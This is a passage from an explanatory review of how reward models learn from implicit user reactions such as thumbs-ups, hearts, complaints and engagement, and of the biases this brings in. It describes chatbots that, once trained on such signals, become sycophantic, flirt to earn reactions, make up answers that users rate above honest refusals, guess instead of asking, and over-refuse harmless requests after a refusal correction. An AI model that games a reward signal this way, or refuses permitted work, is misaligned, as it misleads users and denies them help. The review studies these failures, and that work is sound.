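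OpenAI's language model gpt-oss-120b did the sorting. Its instructions were to look for strong evidence in the user's message, but when the message was unclear, it could grade the answer itself, marking a good answer as positive engagement and a poor one as rejection. *WildReward* doesn't report how many cases were labelled this way. The team also relabelled 12,310 neutral cases as positive because the user had reacted well to a similar exchange within two turns, which increased the number of positive labels by 29%. These figures imply that nearly three in ten of the final labels are positive, compared with about one in eighteen of the non-neutral messages in the first sample. Many of the positive labels therefore probably reflect how the team interpreted messages rather than open thanks from users.

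Even when the classifier reads it correctly, a message such as "this code doesn't run" is a judgement that the user volunteered. WildReward therefore tests volunteered judgements much more than silent behaviour such as copying a paragraph or closing the tab. It also learns mainly from conversations in which the user had a reason to comment.

Each answer in this dataset has a score of its own instead of a rival answer, so the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't fit. The team used *ordinal regression*, which treats the scores as ordered steps without assuming that the steps are equally large. For a conversation and answer $x$ with score $y$, the reward model estimates the probability that $y$ is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and training minimises

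$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbb{1}(y>k)\,\log P(y>k\mid x) + \mathbb{1}(y\le k)\,\log\big(1-P(y>k\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The reward is the expected score,

$$R(x) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} P(y>k\mid x).$$

Suppose the model gives an answer a 90% chance of avoiding outright rejection, a 60% chance of a positive reaction and a 10% chance of explicit satisfaction. The reward is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 2.6. If the user showed positive engagement, the loss is 0.72. If the user rejected the answer outright, the loss is 3.32.

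A WildReward score of 2.6 means the same thing on every prompt, whereas Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point. The team tested this advantage by measuring how well each reward model told welcome answers from unwelcome ones across prompts, using 948 held-out cases from WildChat. WildReward clearly beat the label-trained models, but the test favoured it because the method that sorted its training data also produced the test cases. Two of the researchers had also removed complaints they attributed to personal taste.

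### The benchmark results

The team trained two versions, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on top of the open language model Qwen3 and compared them with eight reward models trained on preference pairs. Most of the tests measure how often a reward model scores a good answer higher than a bad one.

| Test (accuracy in %) | WildReward, 8B | Best label-trained model | Best label-trained model of 8B |
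|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 | 93.1 |
| RM-Bench Easy | 83.5 | 92.2 | 89.8 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 78.4 | 80.0 | 76.6 |
| RM-Bench Hard | 69.7 | 62.8 | 56.9 |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| PPE, correct answers | 65.6 | 64.4 | 64.1 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 | 70.1 |

WildReward beats every label-trained model on two of the seven tests and trails by nine points on RewardBench. It wins three tests against models of its own size.

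WildReward's largest win is on RM-Bench Hard, which tests whether a reward model can pick the factually correct answer despite misleading length and style. Three of the eight label-trained models scored below 50% there, worse than chance. One of them scored 88.9% on the easy part but 42.1% on the hard part. A reward model that had learned labellers' preference for long, polished answers would fail this way. The paper attributes WildReward's win to real users complaining about answers that are wordy and wrong.

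That explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it. All eight label-trained models date from 2024, while Qwen3 came out in 2025, and the team did not train a Qwen3 model on preference pairs. The newer base model could therefore account for some or all of the gain. So could gpt-oss-120b, which applied its own learned standard for a good answer to the unclear cases. A second experiment gives stronger evidence that having many users helps. The team built pairs of equal-sized datasets, one with ten times as many users as the other, and the one with more users consistently produced the better reward model.

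The benchmarks also limit what anyone can conclude about users, because none of them records whether users were satisfied. Their correct answers come from people's labels or from tasks with a checkable result. If a reward model learned something true about users that labellers overlook, it would lose points on a test of human preferences. Checkable answers are a more neutral standard, and WildReward is slightly ahead on PPE's checkable tasks, but correctness is only part of what people want from a chatbot.

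The team also used WildReward for its intended purpose, training a policy. For each of 20,000 prompts, Llama-3.1-8B produced eight answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became a preference pair for DPO. The policy's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM, one of the label-trained models, scored the answers. When the policy's initial version generated all the answers, the average reached only 58.6, which the team attribute to distribution shift.

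ArmoRM is a fairly weak baseline, since it had the lowest score of the eight label-trained models on three of the seven tests above. The biggest gains, from 33.1 to 41.3 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 55.7 to 63.5 on Arena-Hard, were on the two benchmarks where GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. Kirk and colleagues had a related model, GPT-4o, stand in for each of their participants. It recovered the overall order of the four models almost perfectly, but it guessed an individual's favourite only 40% of the time. It also rewarded length and sycophancy about as strongly as people did. Such a judge can estimate average preferences fairly well, but it would miss the biases it shares with labellers.

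### How 572 labels changed the treatment of refusals

Users often complain when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request, so a reward model trained on their reactions can learn to score refusals lower. WildReward used gpt-oss-120b to search the negative labels for such cases and corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data. It then retrained the 4B model without this correction, without the extra positive labels, and without either.

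| Training data | Accuracy where refusing is right | Accuracy where helping is right |
|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without the refusal correction | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Without the extra positive labels | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Without either | 39.7% | 95.5% |

Without the correction, the reward model scored a harmful answer higher than a proper refusal in more than 70% of cases. A developer who looked only at average accuracy on chat, mathematics and code would have missed this failure, because those scores hardly changed.

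The correction reduced accuracy on harmless requests from 97.0% to 72.0%, a drop that *WildReward* does not discuss at length. The corrected model therefore preferred an unnecessary refusal to a helpful answer in more than a quarter of these cases. The extra positive labels also changed the results in both columns, although they had no direct connection with refusals. Since so few labels changed the reward model's preference for refusals this much, it has not learned a stable rule for when to refuse.

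For the correction, the team wrote down what makes a request harmful, such as violence, self-harm or illegal acts, and gpt-oss-120b applied their definition. This information had to come from outside the record of users' behaviour, like Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions.

### Signals that need no comment from the user

WildReward can only learn from users who write something revealing. Other researchers have looked for signals that every conversation produces.

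In *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, Gooding and Grefenstette (2025) tested how well the shape of a conversation, without its words, predicts user satisfaction. They used about 2,100 conversations between an assistant and crowdsourced participants, who stated their goal and rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale. A program turned each message into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The researchers used the distances between messages and the timing of turns to measure, for example, how much the assistant repeated itself and how far the conversation strayed from the goal. They then trained a model, TRACE, to predict satisfaction from these measurements.

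Given two conversations with different ratings, TRACE picked the better-rated one 68.2% of the time. A language model that read the full transcripts did so 70.0% of the time, and a combination of the two reached 80.2%. The structure of a conversation therefore seems to carry information that the language model missed. The comparison somewhat favours TRACE, because the researchers trained it on participants' ratings but only adjusted the language model's prompt.

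Whether a signal helped to predict satisfaction depended on the task. Drift away from the goal was predictive in troubleshooting but not in brainstorming. Across all tasks, longer conversations tended to receive lower ratings, so a reward for keeping people talking would have tended to favour the conversations that users rated lower.

TRACE still needs labels. It learned from satisfaction ratings that participants were asked to give, and some of its measurements require a stated goal, which ordinary logs lack. But it could use a small number of ratings to estimate satisfaction in many unrated conversations. Gooding and Grefenstette also cite a study of ChatGPT use by Chatterji and colleagues, in which classifiers that read the text agreed only marginally with users' own satisfaction ratings. This casts some doubt on WildReward's labels, which come from a classifier of that general kind, although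 the team tried to keep only clear cases.

Chang and colleagues used signals further removed from deliberate judgement, recording mouse movements and, through webcams, gaze. Their 59 crowdworkers asked questions about topics they had chosen and, in 695 cases, read two answers side by side and said which they preferred. Reward models given only the text predicted these preferences correctly about 55% of the time, little better than chance. A model that used mouse and gaze records reached 64%, but that figure is probably too high because the researchers had picked the 50 most useful measurements using the full dataset, including the test cases. With all measurements included, accuracy was 61%.

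Workers tended to read further into answers they liked and to spend more time on them. Mouse activity was most informative for long answers, which they had to scroll through. But the workers could not continue until they had judged both answers, so they were reading to compare. A user with a problem to solve may leave a good answer after one line because it was all she needed.

A more basic obstacle is that a reward model's main job is to score new answers, and a model that needs a record of somebody reading an answer can't score one that nobody has read. Chang and colleagues worked around this by using their model to label the pairs that people had read, then training eight small language models on those labels. Training on labels predicted mainly from mouse data improved the language models' answers by 0.35 points on a ten-point scale, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 0.11 points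 for training on the workers' actual preferences.

The training methods differed, so the result may not mean that predicted preferences are better training data than the preferences themselves, which would be surprising. Each predicted label had a confidence level, which the researchers used to give clear cases more weight, but the workers' choices had none. Adding gaze data made the predictions slightly more accurate but cut the improvement to 0.19, so better prediction did not reliably lead to better answers.

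Users may not accept this kind of recording. Kirk and colleagues asked participants how acceptable they found different ways of personalising an AI system. Methods that rely on instructions or ratings averaged 74 out of 100, and methods that infer preferences from passive data, such as demographics or chat history, averaged 52.5. Tracking facial expressions or eye movements scored lowest, at about 36.

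### Stated and behavioural preferences side by side

The experiment by Kirk and colleagues also collected both stated preferences and behaviour from the same people in the same conversations. Participants ranked and rated the four models and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers recorded which model each participant wrote to first after reading the opening answers, and how many messages and characters the participant sent to each model.

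The stated measures mostly agreed with one another. The model with the highest rating also received the highest bid in 72% of cases. The same model came first on a stated measure and a behavioural one in only 30 to 39% of cases, compared with about 25% expected by chance.

Average ratings and average behaviour also differed. Participants liked the version that adapted to each person and wrote to it slightly more. They liked the version trained on everybody's ratings nearly as much but engaged with it no more than with the original model, so a developer with only the logs would have missed that they clearly preferred it to the original.

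The set-up may have weakened the behavioural signal, because the researchers told participants to talk to each model long enough to form an opinion, and the conversations served the experiment rather than the participants' own tasks. Writing a lot can also be a sign of trouble, as when someone explains for the third time what went wrong. The result is therefore little evidence about copying an answer or abandoning a chat, which may be better indicators. The mismatch does not prove that the stated preferences were right either, since participants also rewarded flattery when they gave them.

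## Which biases enter when nobody is asked to judge?

People's reactions and stated preferences disagree partly because a reaction depends on much more than the quality of the answer. The order of a list, the point in a conversation and politeness all affect the reactions that are logged. Asking people to compare two answers removes some of the resulting biases, but others remain because the people who give preference labels share them.

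### Silence has no fixed meaning

Satisfied users who do nothing become false negatives, as the copied code block example showed, and nearly all users do nothing in ordinary use. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, a chat assistant for programmers, for nine weeks. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on roughly 200 of about 36,000 conversation turns, or 0.6%.

One way to handle the other turns is to count them all as negative. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) did this in *CharacterFlywheel*, at Meta, for chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained *user-signal models*, each of which predicts whether a user will give a reply one kind of reaction, such as a thumbs-up or a heart. They labelled each training example 1 if the user reacted that way and 0 otherwise.

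Suppose that 800 of 1,000 answers satisfy their users, and that 2% of satisfied users click thumbs-up. If every answer without a click counts as negative, the log holds 16 positive examples and 984 negative ones. But 784 of the negative examples, or about 80%, satisfied the user, so the negative examples are about as good as the average answer. A reward model trained on this log can learn which answers attract a thumbs-up, but very little about which ones fail.

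A missing rating sometimes carries information. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of listeners to Yahoo's internet radio service. About 94% said they very often rated songs they loved, and 78% said the same of songs they hated, but only 37% of songs they felt neutral about. On that service, a missing rating was a mild sign of indifference. In a chatbot log, it may mean that the answer was so clear that the user closed the tab, so a rule for interpreting missing ratings on one product can fail on another.

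Preference labels largely remove this bias, but showing two options is not enough. *Copilot Arena* (2025) describes a tool that offers programmers two completions of their code and counts the one they accept as a vote. Programmers can also ignore both and keep typing, which brings the ambiguity back.

### The people who react are unusual

A developer could avoid guessing what it means when a user doesn't react by keeping only the answers that users reacted to. The reward model would then learn from a small group of users who may have little in common with the rest.

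Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, report a deployed system whose user feedback implied that 34% of its answers were good. Their corrected estimate was 83%. Both figures come from their own earlier filing, and the 83% is not based on checking each answer, but ordinary user behaviour could produce a gap this large. Suppose 830 of 1,000 answers are good. If 1% of satisfied users and 9.5% of dissatisfied users leave feedback, the log contains about 8 positive reactions and 16 negative ones, so only about 34% of the feedback is positive.

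Rates of feedback also differ between kinds of conversation, by more than 28 to 1 in that deployment. Suppose half of all conversations are about billing and half are about writing, and users give feedback 28 times as often on billing. Billing conversations then supply 97% of the training data for a reward model that will also score essays.

Feedback can overrepresent either happy or unhappy users, so a developer cannot correct for this bias by adjusting every score upwards. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude gave a thumbs-up in 76% of their ratings in October 2024 and 73% in November, but warns that these users are self-selected and that the conversations they rate may be untypical. In the written follow-ups that *WildReward* examined, complaints far outnumbered praise. The comparison is loose because the products and users were different, but it suggests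 that people use a rating button and a text box for different purposes.

The radio study by Marlin and colleagues shows the effect of self-selection most clearly, because it compares ratings of random and self-selected songs by the same people. In 2006 the researchers asked listeners to rate ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000, and compared these ratings with the ones the listeners had already chosen to give. The main comparison covers 5,400 people. Ratings of four or five stars were many times rarer for the random songs.

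The difference came from which songs listeners rated, not from listeners becoming harsher. In about 1,700 cases, someone had rated the same song both in the study and in normal use, and the two ratings mostly agreed. Listeners could steer the station towards music they liked, and 65% of them said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

Marlin and colleagues add that the usual test of a model hides this problem. It checks how well the model predicts records set aside from training, but those records went through the same selection as the training data. A reward model can therefore predict thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings very accurately and still misjudge most answers.

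Asking for judgements removes this bias if the developer randomly selects which answers people judge, as the radio study did with songs. But the people who agree to judge may still differ from the users. The listeners in the study had volunteered, and paid labellers differ from users in more obvious ways.

### Users can only react to what they saw

The radio listeners mostly heard songs that the station expected them to like. Every log has this *exposure bias*: it contains reactions only to outputs that an earlier system chose to show. Where the system shows several outputs in order, there is also *position bias*, because users look at the top of a list more than the bottom. *Unifying Online and Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2020) separates this from *trust bias*, the tendency to think an item is relevant because the system put it first. For a list of search results, the three combine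 roughly as

$$P(\text{click at rank } k) = P(\text{user examines rank } k) \times P(\text{item looks relevant at rank } k),$$

with the first factor equal to zero for anything the system never displayed.

Two equally useful links, ranked first and fourth, might each appeal to half of the people who read them. If 90% of users read the first link and 30% read the fourth, their click rates are 45% and 15%. If trust in the ranking also makes the first link appeal to 60% of its readers, its click rate rises to 54%. A model trained on clicks would rate the first link more than three times as high as the fourth.

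An eye-tracking study described in *Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback* found that people usually looked at the top two search results but were much more likely to click the first. The first result may have been the best one, so this alone doesn't prove a bias. Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems*, dealt with this by randomly shuffling some lists in a system that delivered ten million article recommendations. Users still clicked the top positions more, regardless of how relevant the articles there were.

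Programmers show the same trust in AI suggestions. *Grounded Copilot* (2022) reports that participants who looked through several code suggestions believed the tool had ranked them and that the top one had to be closest to what they meant. *Copilot Arena* therefore puts its two completions in random order. Users may still favour the top completion, but over many votes this benefits neither model.

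Exposure bias matters more than position bias for a chatbot that gives a single answer. If the deployed policy never answers a medical question in two sentences, the log has no data on whether users would like such a short answer. A reward model will still score one, but it has to extrapolate from longer answers.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, work out when a developer can use recorded choices to predict how people would respond to outputs they haven't seen. One condition is *positivity*, meaning that every combination of prompt and answers had some chance of appearing in the data. No dataset can cover all possible texts, so they also offer a weaker version. They assume that a limited set of features, such as truthfulness, tone and topic, determines how much someone likes an answer, and require only that every combination of those features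 can appear.

Even the weaker condition often comes close to failing, because some features nearly always occur together. Complete answers tend to be long, and questions about work tend to get formal replies. To measure the effect, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a public dataset whose answers are scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and labelled pairs of answers accordingly. They trained reward models on four sets of 15,000 pairs that differed in how strongly the two features were correlated.

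| Correlation between the features in training | Accuracy on new pairs of the same kind | Accuracy on pairs where the features conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The features conflict when one answer is more truthful and the other follows instructions better. Only these pairs show how much weight each feature deserves. If the features are normally distributed, half of all pairs conflict when their correlation is 0, but only 14% do when it is 0.9. The correlation was 0.63 across the full dataset, so the third row is close to ordinary conditions.

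The middle column barely changes, and a developer who tested only on familiar data would see little wrong. But training a policy changes which combinations occur. A policy that learns to follow every instruction by making up facts would produce the conflicting answers that the reward model scores least accurately.

All the training examples in this experiment were comparisons between two answers, so the comparison format does not remove exposure bias. Developers can remove it by controlling what people see. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend generating pairs of answers that differ in a single feature, which a developer can do when collecting preference labels but not when using an existing log.

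### Reactions arrive at the wrong moment

The log attaches each thumbs-up to one message, but the user may be responding to the whole conversation. Nie and colleagues noticed that users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but gave one to the concrete answer that followed. As a result, the user-signal model for thumbs-up favoured verbose replies over clarifying questions.

Suppose users ask for a weekend travel plan without saying where they live. A policy that guesses the city satisfies 50% of them. A policy that first asks for the city satisfies 90% with its next message. One satisfied user in ten clicks thumbs-up, always on the finished plan. The immediate plan therefore gets a thumbs-up 5% of the time and the question never does, although 9% of conversations that begin with the question end in a thumbs-up. A policy trained with a reward model that scores each message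 separately from these clicks will learn to guess instead of asking.

The developer could share the credit for a thumbs-up among all the messages before it. This would reward clarifying questions, but also any mistakes the user had to correct.

The end of a conversation also distorts the data. Nie and colleagues found that users typically clicked thumbs-up as they were leaving, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them a good night. The data therefore link high approval to warm, flattering messages, and the reward model cannot learn from them that the approval was for the help that came before. Nie and colleagues connect this to the sycophancy that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT.

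Users also react to how quickly a product responds. In *Copilot Arena*, programmers were less likely to accept a code completion the longer it took to appear. If a larger model writes better code but takes longer, a log of acceptances will understate its quality.

Preference labels remove the advantage of farewells, because a labeller compares two replies at the same point in the conversation. They help less with clarifying questions. A labeller who sees a question beside a finished plan has to imagine how the conversation would continue, and may pick the reply that contains more. The developer can ask labellers to judge the decision instead of its immediate result, a distinction Knox and colleagues drew, or to compare whole conversations.

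### The conversation gets the credit

The share of positive reactions varied greatly between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so Meta's user-signal models could predict reactions well from the type of conversation while ignoring the quality of the reply. Nie and colleagues also found that the models relied too much on how pleased the user had seemed in earlier turns.

Suppose users give hearts to 10% of good replies and 6% of poor ones in romantic role-play, but to only 2% of good images and 1% of poor ones in image generation. A poor romantic reply is then three times as likely to get a heart as a good image. Most of the variation in the data comes from the type of conversation, which is also the easiest thing for a model to detect.

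A bonus for one type of conversation can do harm even if training only compares replies within a single conversation. The bonus itself would raise all those replies' scores equally, but a reward model that can reduce its error by recognising romance is under less pressure to learn the finer difference between good and poor replies. Replies can also imitate the favoured type. If flirtation predicts hearts, the policy can raise its score by flirting in a conversation about holiday photos.

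Context also affects reward models trained on preference labels. Nie and colleagues found that their label-trained model gave systematically lower scores in longer conversations. To work on the policy's weaknesses, they picked the prompts with the lowest average scores, but role-play and romantic prompts appeared in that selection four times as often as they should have. The damage is smaller than with user signals because both answers in a pair share the same conversation.

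Hiding the conversation from the reward model would not solve the problem, because whether a reply is good depends on the conversation. For example, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the best length is shorter for a summary than for a story.

In a small study, the models that predicted a thumbs-up or a continued conversation agreed closely with Meta's label-trained reward model about which versions of the chatbot were better. They were good enough to compare finished chatbots, but Nie and colleagues concluded that a policy trained directly to raise their scores would exploit their biases. After an unsuccessful model version reinforced that concern, they used the user-signal models only as additional scores for choosing which sampled replies to train on, not in direct reinforcement learning. This decision suggests that the biases were serious in practice, but Nie and colleagues don't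 report how large each one was.

### The person who asks also judges

Context can mislead a reward model even when people compare answers side by side. Many products ask users to choose between two answers to a prompt they have just written. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of a medical chatbot with expert and lay users. Experts ask about specialised topics and like the technical answers they receive. The data then shows that people prefer jargon on those topics, although this preference came from the experts. A patient who asks about the same topics may get an answer she can't understand.

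This is *confounding*, which happens when a hidden trait of the user influences both what she sees and how she judges it. To rule it out, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar assume *unconfoundedness*, meaning that no such trait exists or that the developer has recorded it and taken it into account. They also assume *consistency*, meaning that the recorded label is the choice the person makes when she sees those texts. Together with positivity, these assumptions are enough to infer from recorded choices what people would choose in other situations. They are not strictly necessary, and weaker assumptions may be enough when the data comes from several settings.

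Their second experiment used a well-known Anthropic dataset to measure the effect of confounding. In one half of the dataset, people wrote ordinary requests and judged which answer was more helpful. In the other half, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and judged which answer was less harmful. Other researchers had added artificial labels for whichever goal was missing, so each pair of answers had a label for both. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could then vary how often the labeller's goal matched the type of prompt. They trained on 30,000 comparisons each time.

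The table gives accuracy for two designs. The basic reward model receives the text and the labeller's goal together. The *adversarial* model has a separate output for each goal, and a second network is trained to predict the goal from the model's internal summary of the text. Training penalises the summary when the prediction is correct, which pushes the model to discard information about the goal.

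| Training examples where goal and prompt type match | Basic, matching test pairs | Basic, mismatched test pairs | Adversarial, matching | Adversarial, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 63.7% | 56.7% | 67.9% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 68.4% | 53.5% |

With a 50% match, goal and prompt type are unrelated, so there is no confounding. As the match rises, both models get better at the familiar combinations and worse at the others, where guessing would give 50%. The adversarial design helps considerably if the training data contains some mismatched examples, but makes no useful difference if it contains none, because then nothing in the data separates the goal from the prompt.

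This was a favourable test, since the researchers told the models which goal each labeller had. A developer with a log of user behaviour doesn't know whether a user was an expert, a patient or a student. Behaviour data is also confounded almost by definition, because users choose their own prompts. Assigning prompts to labellers at random breaks the link between person and prompt, but then people judge answers to questions they never asked.

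Even with random prompts, people differ in what they prefer. Suppose 60% of users are lay people who like a brief answer best, then a detailed one, then a highly technical one. The other 40% are experts, who like the detailed answer best, then the technical one, then the brief one. If labellers compare all three pairs equally often, the brief answer wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. The detailed answer wins 40% against the brief one and 100% against the technical one, an average of 70%. A single reward model fitted to these labels therefore ranks the detailed answer first, although most users prefer the brief one.

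This way of ranking, by average success against all the alternatives, is called the *Borda count* in voting theory. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar cite a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that averaging over hidden differences between people amounts to using it. More labels won't change the result, though recording who gave each one would at least let the developer see the two groups.

### Correct refusals look like failures

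When a chatbot rightly refuses to explain how to hurt someone, the log contains the user's reaction but not that of the person the explanation might have harmed. *WildReward* had to correct for users' complaints about these refusals before its reward model would score proper refusals highly. Users also dislike it when a chatbot refuses because it doesn't know the answer.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people a series of 18 questions and replies. Some replies were correct, some were invented and, for most participants, some were refusals. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. They rated invented answers about 0.75 points below correct ones, and the reported gaps put refusals roughly another point and a half lower. Participants did notice something was wrong with the invented answers, as they rated them about 0.8 points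 less accurate than the correct ones.

A policy trained on these ratings would never learn to say it doesn't know, because even wrong answers get higher ratings than refusals. When refusals were rare, explaining the reason for them raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91, still below the rating for invented answers. When refusals were frequent, the explanation made no significant difference.

The participants' complaint about refusals was reasonable, because every question had a known answer that a better system could have given, and they couldn't tell whether the system would otherwise have answered correctly or made something up. They judged the system as a whole more kindly than its individual replies. Nahar and colleagues found no significant difference in overall ratings given after the session between systems that refused often, rarely or never, except that people with a strong dislike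 of uncertainty preferred the system that never refused. A developer could therefore get a fairer judgment of refusals by asking users about a whole session.

The researchers asked for these ratings, so asking people does not remove the bias. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found much the same with refusals in conversations where the user's intent varied. Participants rated direct refusals far below full compliance. Whether the chatbot complied or refused explained 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate they found its reply, while the user's intent explained 0.04%.

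Labels help with refusals only when the instructions tell labellers how to rate them. Complaints are still useful evidence that a chatbot refuses harmless requests, but somebody has to decide which refusals were right.

### Polite users and invisible mistakes

People often encourage a machine that is doing badly. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) describes experiments by Knox and Stone with TAMER, a method in which a person trains a program by praising or criticising what it does. Trainers gave more praise than criticism overall. When they had to critique a program that played Tetris terribly, 17% of them kept giving it positive feedback.

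Too much praise can inflate the scores and also teach a robot to avoid its goal. Suppose a trainer gives a robot 1 point for every step that looks like an honest effort and 5 points for reaching the goal, which ends the task. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking in circles forever earns a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points, twice as much as reaching the goal immediately.

Such kindness remains in ratings on a scale, whether or not anyone asked for them, but it largely cancels out in comparisons, because a labeller who likes both answers still has to pick one.

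Mistakes that nobody notices are harder to deal with. If a user copies a summary with an invented sales figure into her report, the log records a success. A user may also thank an assistant for a task it did not complete. Nahar and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI persona made up answers to 52% of the questions it could not answer. Users accepted more than half of these false answers. In Nahar and colleagues' own study, the participants who most disliked uncertainty were worse at telling correct answers from invented ones. If such people are also quicker to react to a confident answer, the log will contain even fewer signs of error.

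Preference labels help here only if the labeller can find the mistake, which takes time, sources and sometimes expert knowledge. A labeller who compares two summaries without opening the original document will miss the false sales figure just as the user did, and may prefer the summary that contains it because the figure makes that summary more specific.

| Bias | Cause | Do human preference labels cure it? |
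|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous silence | Most users do nothing, whether satisfied or not | Yes, if labellers must choose or visibly skip |
| Uneven reactions | Some users and kinds of output produce more feedback than others | Mostly, if the developer samples outputs at random, but labellers may differ from users |
| Exposure | The log covers only what the deployed policy showed | Only if the developer adds kinds of answer that the policy rarely gives |
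| Position | Users look at the top item first and trust it more | Yes, if the order is random |
| Timing | Users reward the final answer or the farewell for earlier help | Yes for farewells, partly for clarifying questions |
| Context | The type of conversation and the user's mood affect reactions to any reply | Mostly, since both answers share one conversation |
| Confounding | The same person chooses the prompt and judges the answer | Only if labellers get prompts at random or the developer records their goals |
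| Differences between users | One score averages over people who want different things | No |
| Punished refusals | The user wanted an answer and cannot see what the refusal prevented | Only with instructions on when refusing is right |
| Politeness | People encourage a system that is failing | Yes for comparisons, no for ratings |
| Unseen mistakes | The user cannot tell that the answer is wrong | Only if labellers can check it |

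## What happens when a model is trained to earn user reactions?

A biased reward model does limited harm when a developer uses it only to compare finished chatbots. Training a policy on it is riskier, because training optimizes the policy for whatever scores highly.

### Rewarding engagement in early chatbots

Chai runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues trained small reward models on the app's logs. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each user message, and the app showed the user the one that the reward model scored highest. This method, *best-of-N sampling*, leaves the chatbot unchanged.

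The researchers compared three versions with the unfiltered chatbot, giving each to a separate group of new users for 30 days.

| What the reward model predicts | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

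The signal that lengthened conversations the most increased user retention the least. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which a long session can include a lot of time the user did not want to spend. Coming back after a month is probably a better sign of satisfaction, but it still measures engagement. Irvine and colleagues did not test whether users were better off, or how the selected replies differed from the others.

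In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, a public chatbot from Meta, to train a separate classifier for each user signal. Each classifier picked the best of 20 candidate replies. Crowdworkers compared the picks with the original chatbot's replies, and a language model checked them for unwanted traits. The language model's judgements matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time.

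| Signal used to pick replies | Lead over the original, in percentage points | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user replied at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user wrote at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| The user wrote at least 5 words and sounded joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Rewarding a chatbot for any user reply made its messages more controversial and unfriendly, possibly because provoked users are likely to answer. Rewarding it for joyful replies halved the controversial messages. The data and method were the same each time, so the choice of signal caused the difference. But rewarding joy also introduces a bias, because a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects such as social injustice, as Pang and colleagues point out.

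Both experiments used only mild optimisation. Picking the best of $N$ replies moves a chatbot away from its starting point by a KL divergence of at most $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, which is 0.64 for 4 candidates and 2.05 for 20. The chatbot can also only produce replies it would sometimes have written without selection, a limit that training the chatbot itself removes.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the policy itself. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, and they do so for about 0.1% of replies. The team chose hearts partly because they correlated with users coming back. Users who gave hearts to ten percentage points more of the replies they received on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These correlations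 may arise because people who already like a chatbot both react to more replies and return more often.

The researchers collected a million replies and labelled each one 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it did not. They included 100,000 replies with hearts because a random million would have contained only about 1,000. They then trained a model with 8 billion parameters to estimate the probability of a heart from the reply and up to ten earlier turns. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with a heart higher 85% of the time. The two replies usually came from different conversations, so some of this accuracy may come from recognising the kinds of conversation in which people give hearts.

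Learning from single replies instead of pairs was not the main weakness. In a side experiment, the team kept only one answer from each pair in a public set of human preference labels, marked as accepted or rejected. A reward model trained on these single answers lost only about 3% in accuracy at ranking pairs. But those marks came from people who had compared answers, whereas a user who leaves no heart usually isn't judging the reply.

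The heart model's scores also tracked real users' reactions. Ten earlier versions of the chatbot answered the same 10,000 prompts, and Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the versions' average scores and the changes in the rate of heart reactions that Meta had measured in A/B tests.

The team then trained three policies from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. All three had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward, both learned from human labels, and they differed only in the weight on hearts. In training, the team repeatedly sampled four replies and reinforced the best one, with a KL penalty. Each policy then answered about a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

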